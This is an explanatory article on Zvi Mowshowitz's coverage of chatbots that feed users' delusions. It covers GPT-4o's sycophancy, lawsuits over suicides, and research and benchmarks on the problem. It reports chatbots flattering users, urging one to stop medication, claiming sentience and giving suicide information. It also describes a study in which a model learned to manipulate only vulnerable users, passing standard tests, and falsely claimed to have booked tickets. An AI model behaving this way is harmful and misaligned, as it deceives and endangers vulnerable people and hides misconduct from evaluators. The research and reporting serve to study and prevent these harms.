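# "You Drive Me Crazy" and "AI Craziness": Zvi Mowshowitz on chatbots and delusion

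## What do the two headings refer to, and why "crazy" rather than "psychosis"?

"You Drive Me Crazy" is a recurring section in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on artificial intelligence, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. From September 2025, he also published separate posts on the same subject under the title "AI Craziness". In both, he collected reports of people whose beliefs, attachments or moods went badly wrong during heavy use of chatbots, most often OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in most of the 2025 cases. Mowshowitz sometimes used the common name for this, "AI psychosis", but he thought it described most of these people poorly.

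The newsletter is weekly and very long. DWATV Podcast's *A Note from Your DWATV Audio Producer* put the audio version of the hundredth AI issue at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Mowshowitz quotes what other people wrote that week, much of it on social media, and comments between the quotations. He sorts the material under headings that he reuses from issue to issue, such as "They Took Our Jobs" for employment and "The Lighter Side" for jokes. Mowshowitz rarely defines a heading, but a regular reader knows roughly what each one covers.

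### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. It predates GPT-4o. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a 2023 study in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that assistants tuned on human feedback repeated users' mistakes and fitted their answers to users' beliefs. Training on user feedback is one form of this tuning, in which the developer collects users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers they approve of.

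On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. A user in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* quoted the company's stated aim of making the default personality feel "more intuitive and effective", but complained that the model now called people brilliant, visionary, and sometimes even divine. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* described worse examples, including the model egging on users who seemed to be in the middle of psychotic episodes and encouraging someone to emotionally abuse a partner. Transformer also reported that lots of users seemed to like the new manner, which is a problem for a company that trains its models on what users like.

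About 48 hours after the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promised fixes within the week, the technology site BGR reported. The company had rolled the update back by May 1, when Goldman (2025) published *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, which was short, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this explanation on his blog but found it "relatively thin", and thought the most notable thing was that OpenAI had published it at all (Willison, 2025). He was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service outage.

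Mowshowitz went through that second explanation in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025). Before a release, OpenAI's own experts tried the model and did "vibe checks". Safety testers looked mostly for malicious use and for bad answers in high-stakes areas such as suicide and health, and a limited set of users tried the new version. OpenAI blamed a change to the reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to raise. The main signal had been limiting sycophancy, but OpenAI diluted it by adding other sources of feedback, including users' reactions, which, as OpenAI measured them, favour flattery. The company also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse, though not consistently.

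Mowshowitz still considered GPT-4o a sycophant after the rollback. In early July 2025, he titled a section of *AI #123* "GPT-4o Is An Absurd Sycophant" and cited a post by a user who had found ChatGPT still effusively praising bad ideas, in this case edible chair legs. He conceded that it was perhaps a little better.

### How the headings came about

Mowshowitz at first had no regular heading for the subject. In a May 2025 issue he mentioned it under "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon", his usual heading for fakes and bots, remarking that "for now it's psychosis". He first covered it at length in *AI #121 Part 2*, on June 20, 2025, in a section headed "ChatGPT Can Drive People Crazy". An article by Kashmir Hill in The New York Times prompted the section. It described several people whose lives were severely disrupted during conversations with ChatGPT. Mowshowitz opened the issue by listing,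 among the week's nearer-term problems, ChatGPT "driving an increasing number of people crazy".

"You Drive Me Crazy" became a regular heading over that summer. It is missing from the contents list of the early July issue but appears in that of *AI #129* (2025), from August, which came out the week after OpenAI released GPT-5, tried to retire GPT-4o along with its other older models, and brought it back for paying subscribers when users protested. The section begins with Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who had received messages pleading for GPT-4o's return and noticed that GPT-4o had clearly written many of them. The rest covers a psychiatrist's account of patients in hospital, one man's long delusion about a discovery, and a physicist who keeps receiving hundred-page theories of consciousness by email. Mowshowitz used the heading again in AI #131 later that month and in AI #139 in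 October, and was still using it in May 2026, in *AI #168*.

The separate posts began in September 2025 with *AI Craziness Notes*, where Mowshowitz came closest to defining either heading, as cases of AI "driving people crazy, or reinforcing their craziness". He expected that the subject would, "alas", need an ongoing series. A reader commented that the subject still seemed to fit better in the weekly post. Two more separate posts followed that autumn, one in October about what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing to mitigate the problem and one in November about further suicide lawsuits and the fate of GPT-4o.

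### The case against "psychosis"

In medicine, psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically with delusions or hallucinations. "AI psychosis" (or "LLM psychosis", after the large language models that chatbots run on) is a non-clinical name for delusions or breaks with reality that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander more bluntly describes people who "go crazy after talking to chatbots too much". He then asks whether the term makes sense, since if psychosis is a biological disease, the idea of getting it from a chatbot may be as confused as the idea of getting diabetes from one.

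One complaint about the name is that it implies AI causes psychosis. Keith Sakata, the psychiatrist in the August issue, holds that as far as anyone knows AI does not cause psychosis but "unmasks" it in people who are already close to it, often after lost sleep, drugs or a mood episode. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, Sakata compares the process to *folie à deux*, in which two people with early delusions reinforce each other, and the article describes it as "less A.I.-induced than A.I.-assisted". Clinicians who write up cases tend to use "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves open whether the chatbot started the illness or aggravated it. Mowshowitz mostly accepted Sakata's picture. He agreed in *AI #129* that current systems need some existing predisposition, but added that setting it off still counts, since many of these people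 would otherwise never have become ill.

Mowshowitz's own objection is different. In *AI #139* (October 2025), he explains that he says "driving people crazy" because "LLM psychosis" is "a pretty poor fit" for what happens to most of those affected, which mostly does not resemble ordinary psychosis. He had already shown some unease about the word in September, when he discussed the term "Yes-Man Psychosis". The researcher John Wentworth had coined it for rulers whose subordinates tell them only what they want to hear, such as Mao during the Great Leap Forward and Vladimir Putin when he expected a three-day war in Ukraine. Mowshowitz thought that this and LLM psychosis had a common cause, in minds that chase approval instead of matching reality, but that "psychosis" was mostly the wrong word for the rulers.

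Mowshowitz relied on an analysis of the chatbot users by the pseudonymous writer Thebes, which he quoted at length in *AI #139*. Thebes considers three roles a chatbot might play in somebody's breakdown and argues that none of them fits both psychosis and the facts.

Thebes objects to three views of the chatbot's role in these cases. On the first, the chatbot is a companion, a false friend who draws the user deeper into madness. Thebes objects that psychosis is a disease of social alienation, while most of these users have strong bonds with the particular chatbot character they talk to. On the second, the chatbot is an object onto which the user projects a relationship whose contradictions slowly feed the delusion. Thebes gives much the same answer, because psychosis also alienates people from the world of objects and these users stay attached. On the third, the chatbot is a mirror, with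 no more influence on its user than a notebook full of paranoid scribbles. Thebes thinks this view is the weakest of the three. The same themes (recursion, resonance, spirals, physics, sigils) recur across transcripts, even when models talk to each other with no human present. GPT-4o carries no memory from one user to another, so Thebes concludes that the model must be bringing these themes into the conversation.

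The arguments are not equally good. The objections to the companion and the object both depend on a theory of psychosis as alienation, and a doctor who goes by delusions and lost contact with reality has no need of that theory. The case report *You’re Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman, with no earlier psychosis or mania, who came to believe during immersive chatbot use that she was in contact with her dead brother. She was taking prescription stimulants and short of sleep, she went into hospital, and antipsychotic medication cleared the delusion for a time. Absorption in a chatbot and psychosis proper can evidently go together. The argument against the mirror is much stronger because it rests on something anybody can check, namely what models write when left to themselves. It does not quite prove that the model raised the subject in every case, since users also read one another's posts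 and pick up the vocabulary there. (Mowshowitz himself garbled this part. In his October post he summarised the three roles as though Thebes had proposed them, when Thebes had rejected all three.)

Having put the word aside, Thebes sorts the users into groups:

- Cranks, who in an earlier period would have posted typewritten theories of everything to random physics professors, and until recently would have uploaded them to viXra, a site that accepts papers more or less unfiltered.
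- "Occult-leaning ai boyfriend people", who begin a relationship with a chatbot companion and drift into a home-made mysticism of spirals and awakening. Sometimes the chatbot brings it up. Sometimes the user does, as a way to preserve the companion's personality when one conversation runs out of room and another has to begin. Thebes thinks this rarely escalates to psychosis.
- A relatively small number who really are psychotic, many of whom seem to have been so, or close to it, before they met the chatbot.

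Another pseudonymous writer, xlr8harder, proposed a fourth kind of case, "something approaching a kind of mania", which overlaps with the cranks. In these cases, the model agrees with and builds on whatever the user offers, and the user ends up with an inflated view of their ideas or of how special they are.

Mowshowitz adopted Thebes's categories but disagreed with Thebes's view that most of the alarm is overblown. He considers falling into AI occultism or going "full crank" far better than a psychotic break, but "still a tragedy".

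Both of them say that the psychotic group is the small one, but neither counted. Thebes relied on published transcripts and time spent reading the forums where such users gather. These sources are reasonable for identifying the types of user but poor for estimating their proportions, because people in psychiatric wards generally aren't posting on Reddit. Thebes also classes one man as psychotic from a distance, based on his cadence and his talk of a UFO abduction. The claim that most people affected are not psychotic is therefore an informed impression, though it is probably right, if only because "affected" includes so many milder problems.

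### What the loose word covers

By the end of October Mowshowitz was separating four problems under the "AI Craziness" title:

- The things that people group together as AI psychosis, a name he called somewhat misleading. They run from chatbots that encourage crank ideas, or assure someone that they are always right in fights with their partner, to actual psychotic breaks.
- Trouble around AI consciousness. He meant both the harm that believing in it does to some people and the possibility that some AI systems are conscious, or have mental health problems of their own.
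- Chatbot use as an addictive and isolating habit.
- Suicide and suicidal thoughts.

For a list like this "crazy" has some advantages over "psychosis". Mowshowitz can put a man with a worthless theory of physics next to a woman in hospital without diagnosing either of them from a screenshot. And his September wording, "or reinforcing their craziness", makes room for Sakata's patients, who were vulnerable already. (The weekly heading is less careful, since "You Drive Me Crazy" does assign the blame.)

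The drawback of "crazy" is that nobody can say where it begins. Emergency rooms can count psychotic breaks, but that count would miss nearly everyone in Thebes's first two groups. A person can be suicidal without believing anything false. Belief that a chatbot is conscious is harder to classify. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* objected to including Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, arguing that Lemoine had merely applied a relaxed standard of consciousness. That objection is harder to support when the word is "crazy", which has much less of a definition to appeal to than "psychosis" does.

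The weekly heading has since broadened further. In the May 2026 issue, Mowshowitz used it for a lawsuit against OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT gave to the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University, including how to use the gun. He asked whether the company should have a duty to detect and report intentions like the gunman's, and did not discuss delusion.

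## What happened in the cases he collected?

Mowshowitz took his cases from newspapers, court filings and other people's posts, and added his own judgments. The earliest detailed cases come from Kashmir Hill's June 2025 article in the New York Times, which prompted his first long section on the subject.

### Torres, Allyson and Taylor

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had been discussing with ChatGPT the theory that the world is a computer simulation. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality, though he was taking sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug. ChatGPT told him to stop taking both, take more ketamine and have "minimal interaction" with other people. He did as it said and cut off his friends and family. When he asked whether he could fly if he believed it with his whole soul, ChatGPT said he could.

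Torres eventually told ChatGPT to stop flattering him and tell the truth. It replied, "You were supposed to break." When he questioned it further, it said that it had done the same to 12 others and that he was the first to survive and demand reform. So his first delusion gave way to a second, in which he had to warn the world. Mowshowitz's favourite part of the story is that GPT-4o responded to a complaint about sycophancy by being sycophantic about the complaint. In a third delusion, Torres believed that the AI was sentient and that OpenAI must not remove its morality. He gave Hill a transcript of more than 2,000 pages, which covered a single week.

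Allyson, a 29-year-old mother of two, became obsessed with talking to ChatGPT about supernatural entities. She attacked her husband, Andrew, and was charged with assault. The couple later divorced.

Alexander Taylor, 35, had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He had used ChatGPT for years without trouble until March 2025, when he began writing a novel with its help and the conversations turned to whether AI is sentient. He fell in love with an entity called Juliet, whom he reached through ChatGPT. When he asked for her, it replied, "She hears you." In April he decided that OpenAI had killed Juliet, and he asked ChatGPT for personal information about the company's executives so he could take revenge. His father, Kent, told him that the AI was an "echo chamber", and Alexander punched him. Kent called the police, then called again to tell them his son was mentally ill and ask them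 to bring nonlethal weapons. While Alexander waited outside the house, he told ChatGPT that he was going to die that day, and it offered him crisis resources. When the officers arrived, he ran at them with a weapon, and they shot and killed him.

Mowshowitz considered this the most important of the three cases and the offer of crisis resources "too little, too late", though he thought one could fault the police as well. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, used Taylor's death as evidence that AI models do not turn out well-intentioned by default.)

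Hill heard of Taylor through a Reddit post. Allyson's husband had told a friend who works in AI, the friend posted about it, and many people, including Kent Taylor, replied with similar stories. People whose families had no trouble with ChatGPT had no reason to reply. Torres's chatbot had told him to go public. Cases that reach a newspaper in these ways can show that ChatGPT said such things to people in such states, and the 2,000 pages of transcript are strong evidence that it did. But they are almost no help in estimating how often this happens. Mowshowitz accepted this. He wrote that people have always gone crazy, sometimes over delusional love, and that a handful of anecdotes would not prove that anything was wrong, so one had to look at the details of the conversations and at the base rates.

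### Allan Brooks and "He sees it now"

Hill also reported the most detailed case in *AI #129*, from August 2025, this time with Dylan Freedman. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent several weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT, which he called Lawrence, had made a great mathematical discovery. He asked it for reality checks along the way, but by then the conversation was too deep in the delusion for the answers to help. He broke free of the belief by describing the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he used at work. Gemini put the chances that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

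In that issue's contents list, Mowshowitz describes the section as "He sees it now. Who will see it soon?" and never explains who "he" is. It could be Brooks, but Roon is more likely. The section opens with Roon, an OpenAI employee, alarmed at receiving pleas for GPT-4o that GPT-4o had written, and "Who will see it soon?" makes more sense about people in the industry than about a man recovering from a delusion.

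The same issue quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who at first suspected that these were mentally ill people who happened to use AI. She changed her mind after enough stories about people with no history of mental illness. That was reasonable, but "no history" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it usually rests on the word of the user or the family, and because nobody has a history of psychosis before their first episode.

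### More cranks, or cranks who write more?

Mowshowitz looked for evidence of how common such cases were from people who hear from cranks. The closest thing to a count came from Raymond Arnold, a moderator of the forum LessWrong, where moderators review new users every day. Arnold reported that 7 to 20 new users a day were now of a type he called "slightly unhinged crackpot" and seemed to be using chatbots as collaborators. From memory, he thought the figure before ChatGPT was about 2 to 5. Many had a physics theory of everything, and others reported that a chatbot had described some kind of conscious experience.

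In July 2025 Mowshowitz added that the rate of rejected posts on LessWrong had risen tenfold in two years, far faster than the site's user base. Many of the writers believed they had reached an insight about consciousness or philosophy by talking to a chatbot, which then helped them write it up.

Journalists and scientists received similar messages. Quite a few people wrote to technology reporters at The New York Times claiming to have unlocked hidden knowledge with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT had then told them to blow the whistle. The physicist Brian Keating wrote that he had been sent a hundred-page PDF about consciousness, his fourth that month. The one he read in full began with professional formatting and citations, but the mathematics got shakier around page 20, and by page 75 the writer was saying that his wife did not understand him.

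Mowshowitz took the moderators' figures as a sign that "crazy is getting more prevalent". But the figures count pieces of writing, which chatbots make much easier to produce. William Eden, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #129*, suggested that ChatGPT may not be making any additional people crazy, and may just be helping those who already were to organise their thoughts and contact more public figures. Arnold could not tell whether chatbots were creating these newcomers or only telling them to go to LessWrong. The tenfold rise in rejections also depends on how the moderators treat text written with AI, whatever the submitter's state of mind.

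Mowshowitz agreed with Eden that AI makes existing cranks more productive. He thought this was bad enough, because a crank working alone wastes only his own time, while "an army of cranks" demands everyone else's. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Brooks, for one, seems to have claimed no great discovery until ChatGPT helped him come up with one. To find out how much each explanation accounts for, someone would have to ask the newcomers how long they had held their theories before they first used a chatbot, and how many people they had told by then.

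### Adam Raine and Laura Reiley's daughter

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in the first wrongful-death case against the company. Hill reported that Adam began telling ChatGPT in late November 2024 that he felt numb and saw no meaning in life. It answered with sympathy and encouraged him to think about what did feel meaningful. When he asked about methods of suicide in January, it gave him information.

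In their complaint, as summarised by Fortune (2025), the parents also allege that ChatGPT gave Adam instructions, helped him write a suicide note and advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt. They further allege that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to make its users psychologically dependent. A court can check the quoted messages against the chat logs, though the family's lawyers chose which ones to quote. The logs can't show what OpenAI intended, or whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT.

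Mowshowitz called the case "the worst tragedy so far" in *AI #131 Part 1* (2025). He noted that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged Adam to reach out to others and that GPT-4o had a perfect score on OpenAI's own self-harm tests. He concluded from this that the safeguards fail in long conversations. He thought OpenAI had "definitely screwed up" and should probably at least have to settle on damages, but he was not sure that it should lose. He had less sympathy for the changes to ChatGPT that the parents wanted the court to order. He agreed with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, that the lawsuit was the legal system working as designed, and he saw no need for a new law where ordinary tort law was enough.

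Mowshowitz judged the death of Laura Reiley's daughter Sophie differently. He thinks she died in spite of ChatGPT, not because of it. Reiley wrote in The New York Times in August 2025 that Sophie had confided in ChatGPT for months before she killed herself. ChatGPT had urged her to get professional help, but Reiley thought it had also made it easier for Sophie to hide the worst from people who could have stepped in.

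In September Mowshowitz wrote that he would be "very surprised" if chatbots made things worse on balance for suicidal users. He argued that most of the conversations begin with the model urging the user to seek help, and that many of these users had already turned to people who ignored them. He therefore rejected Ben Recht's proposal to end any conversation that turns to suicide. He had no figures for the overall effect, so his view of it is a guess. A death can lead to an article or a lawsuit, while someone who feels better after talking to ChatGPT leaves no public record.

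Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* is even warier of such cases. It describes a desperate need to blame something after a suicide, first cyberbullying, then social media, then Amazon, and now generative AI. That warning about causes is fair, but it applies less to the Raine complaint's narrower charge that a product gave a suicidal boy information it should have withheld.

### The seven lawsuits of November 2025

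On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California state courts. The claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence. Fortune (2025) reported the central allegation, that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative.

Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide. The Social Media Victims Law Center named them as Zane Shamblin, 23, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. Pixel Envy's *Lawsuits Allege OpenAI Encouraged Suicide and Harmful Delusions* quotes Hill's account of some of the complaints. Lacey's father says his son talked to ChatGPT about suicide for a month before he died. Enneking's mother says her son asked ChatGPT what would make OpenAI's reviewers report his plan to the police.

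The other three plaintiffs survived: Brooks, Hannah Madden (32) and Jacob Irwin (30). Irwin had asked ChatGPT about his theory of faster-than-light travel. According to Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers*, ChatGPT ranked the theory among the "most robust" systems ever proposed, and Irwin says in his suit that this flattery helped push him into a psychotic episode.

These are all allegations, and lawyers write a complaint to win, leaving out whatever helps the other side. All seven complaints describe users who drift away from their families while ChatGPT validates them, but this similarity is weaker evidence because the same two organisations filed them all. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, points out that several of these people were already using ChatGPT before OpenAI made it more humanlike and validating in 2024. If the older version did them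 no harm, that is better evidence against the newer one than a shocking transcript, although other things in their lives may have changed too.

### The litigation since then

The suits were still ongoing in December 2025, according to PolitiFact. Harrison Dupré's *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o the following month. New cases kept coming. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. The plaintiff in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* had a known illness, as Taylor did, and says that ChatGPT worsened his delusions. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

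On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* lists sycophancy among the subjects, along with advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and seniors, and the ways OpenAI keeps users engaged. OpenAI responded by citing its measures to protect children, Fortune (2026) reported. Florida has sued the company and Altman, according to CBS News.

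Unlike the families, the states can subpoena internal records about how OpenAI measured and rewarded engagement. Those records would bear directly on the claim that the company knew what GPT-4o was doing.

OpenAI's legal defence is clearest in the Florida State University shooting case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument would be harder to make about Raine, whose parents say he told ChatGPT what he intended. An expert in the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* says that a judgment holding an AI company directly liable for a death would set a precedent and could bring many more suits.

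## Why would a chatbot feed a delusion, and does that make it misaligned?

Mowshowitz's explanation starts with training on user feedback. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. In a long conversation, the model also builds on its earlier answers, and sometimes on memories of previous chats, so a story it has developed with the user carries over into each new reply. Each reply makes the user a little surer of the story, and they take more of it for granted in their next message.

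The evidence for some of these steps is much better than for others.

### Do people reward agreement?

People do tend to prefer the more agreeable chatbot answer, but less than one might expect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. They counted how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among Anthropic's paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and people often preferred agreement where the user was right.

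The average hides some bad results, though. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Mowshowitz had noticed in September 2025 that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini tended to do better in Arena than elsewhere, and that they also had the biggest problems with sycophancy.

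*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows formally why even a weak preference for agreement can matter. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer first trains a scoring model on people's choices, then trains the chatbot to score well. To a first approximation, the effect on agreement depends on the covariance between agreeing and scoring well, taken across the answers the chatbot was already inclined to give. Suppose that before this training the chatbot endorsed a user's mistaken belief with probability p, and that such answers score g points higher on average than the others. The covariance is then p(1 − p)g. If g is positive, agreement goes up, even if g is small and nobody at the company wanted flattery. If p is zero, agreement doesn't increase, because this kind of training can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes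 gives.

Developers can also let another model do the scoring, but that doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scoring rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than the same model trained with rules that de-emphasised them. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. When values were picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

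### The model that learned whom to manipulate

Hill's June 2025 article mentioned an older experiment on what happens when the approval comes from vulnerable people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, these users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded the model for supporting them. Within a few rounds, the model supported them. Mowshowitz thought this result was obvious but was glad of the confirmation. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed.

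The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. Background notes described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and everybody else as independent. The model learned to encourage the 2% and gave the rest sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

Attempts at prevention worked poorly. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Having another model throw out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced lies with attempts to talk the user out of the trip. (Mowshowitz's summary ran two results together. He wrote that the model learns subtler techniques for the users who are not vulnerable. In fact it treated those users normally, and the subtler manipulation came from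 the filtering.)

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and small language models played most of the users, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when a real person chats with a bot for weeks. But it does show how training could produce a chatbot that seems fine to almost everyone who tries it, including professional testers.

### Long conversations, memory and the user's side

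Bhattacharjee and colleagues again provide the best figures on the effect of memory. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. An earlier conversation full of personal detail also raised it, even when the details were about someone else. A long stretch of impersonal, analytical text lowered it slightly, so in this test the increase came from the personal material rather than from length alone.

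Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, looked at length using real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm. They gave newer models the transcript up to some message from the user and let each model write the next reply. Every model behaved better than the chatbots in the original transcripts, and nearly all of the harmful behaviours still turned up at some rate. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, giving the model more of the earlier conversation went with more delusional replies. Their figures may be too low for real products, which have memory and other features that the replay leaves out. (OpenAI and Google helped fund the work, according to *DelusionEval*'s acknowledgements.)

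Adele Lopez, who writes on LessWrong, offers an explanation in *A Simple Model of AI "Psychosis"* for why a model would go along with its own earlier nonsense. A language model continues a text in the way that fits best, so with every reply it infers again what kind of character would be having this conversation. If the user casually treats an odd doctrine as a shared belief, the best fit is a character who shares it and believes related things too. Lopez calls this gullibility and thinks that people often mistake it for sycophancy. The distinction matters for the fix because a model can stop praising its users and still absorb their premises.

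Lopez also suggests in the same post that most of the affected users have mania, ranging from mild to severe, and that a sycophantic chatbot contributes to nearly every symptom in the diagnostic list. Its flattery inflates self-esteem, its constant availability encourages talkativeness and racing thoughts, and late nights spent chatting reduce sleep. A reader objected that the symptom is a reduced need for sleep, not staying up late and feeling terrible the next day. That is a fair correction, though lost sleep can itself trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. Lopez says outright that the post doesn't try to prove this explanation.

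Nobody else has proved that a chatbot's replies raise its user's conviction, either. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but they could be a cause or a result of that length. Without logs from people who came to no harm, we also can't easily tell how unusual these numbers are. The idea that replies raise conviction is plausible and fits the cases, but it remains the least tested part of the explanation.

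### Two tests with simulated users

Two tests from August 2025 directly measured how chatbots respond to delusional users. In *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), Tim Hua had xAI's Grok-4 play nine users who become steadily more psychotic over 12 messages. One is a recently divorced data analyst who starts by asking about prime numbers in nature and ends up selling her house to fund a channel about her discovery. Grok-4 also graded the eleven tested models' replies on how far they confirmed the delusion, how much they pushed back and whether they recommended professional help. It also applied nine criteria that another model had drawn from a therapy manual for psychosis.

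DeepSeek-v3 was by far the worst, and at one point encouraged a user who proposed to jump off a mountain. Gemini 2.5 Pro was surprisingly sycophantic. GPT-4o was slightly more so, though it began to resist as users became self-destructive. GPT-5 was much better. Claude 4 Sonnet did well, and Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, flatly refused to entertain the delusions.

Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench uses 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. Kimi-K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who may chase conspiracy theories or brainstorm wild ideas, depending on the scenario, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored above 86 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Claude 4 Sonnet did badly, even worse than GPT-4o.

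Hua guessed that Claude responds to the obvious signs of strain in his users, who have lost a job or a marriage and are drifting away from friends and family. The Spiral-Bench seeker is only excited. Hua tried some of the Spiral-Bench messages on Claude's own website and got "all sorts of crazy stuff", while his own messages had no such effect. A commentator called Near suggested instead that Claude gets carried away by particular kinds of idea, whereas GPT-4o will go along with anything, though less excitedly. Mowshowitz thought Near was closest to the truth. Hua's explanation looks stronger to the extent that the two tests cover the same subjects. Six of his nine users were absorbed in grand scientific discoveries or the simulation theory, and Claude still handled them well. Running Spiral-Bench again with a seeker who is just as cheerful but recently divorced would help to settle the question.

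Mowshowitz had two reservations about Spiral-Bench. First, it automatically marks any claim of AI consciousness as risky or delusional, but he considers it an open question whether language models in general are conscious, and he doesn't think discussing it is obviously harmful. The bad cases he remembered all involved a user who believed that one particular chatbot had woken up. Second, he wanted more varied scenarios, topics and personalities, and the contradictory results for Claude support this criticism.

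Another problem with tests of this kind is that they reach the models through the programming interface that software developers use, not the ordinary ChatGPT website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two over 56 conversations and found large differences. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on the website, which agrees with Hua's results. But the same model did the opposite when the researchers tested it again through the programming interface two months later. A ranking from August 2025 therefore describes, at best, how those models behaved that month.

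Yudkowsky praised Hua's work but objected to using therapeutic practice as the standard. One of the nine criteria rewards gentle, open-ended questions that avoid confronting the patient. Yudkowsky didn't want developers to train a model to manage people's feelings while steering them away from their mistakes, particularly a model that scientists will also use for research. He would rather it blurted out that the human is wrong. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that the average user would.

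Hua agreed that the scientist and the therapist should preferably be separate models. He also guessed that a lightly trained model would already be better than at least 20% of the cheap, accessible therapists in the United States, and pointed out that many people will never see a therapist. The two standards conflict over Kimi-K2's blunt refusals, which are what Yudkowsky asked for but what the therapy manual advises against. The choice of standard mattered less for most models, since Hua found that models that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others.

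### Sycophancy in ordinary use

Simulated users and harmed users are both extreme cases, but Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers more ordinary ones. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, an automated classifier picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

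Part of the 38% comes from people asking for tarot or astrology readings and Claude playing the fortune teller, ThePrint reported. A flattering horoscope is much less serious than a psychotic break, so the figure is easy to misread. Spirituality also accounts for less than 5% of the guidance conversations.

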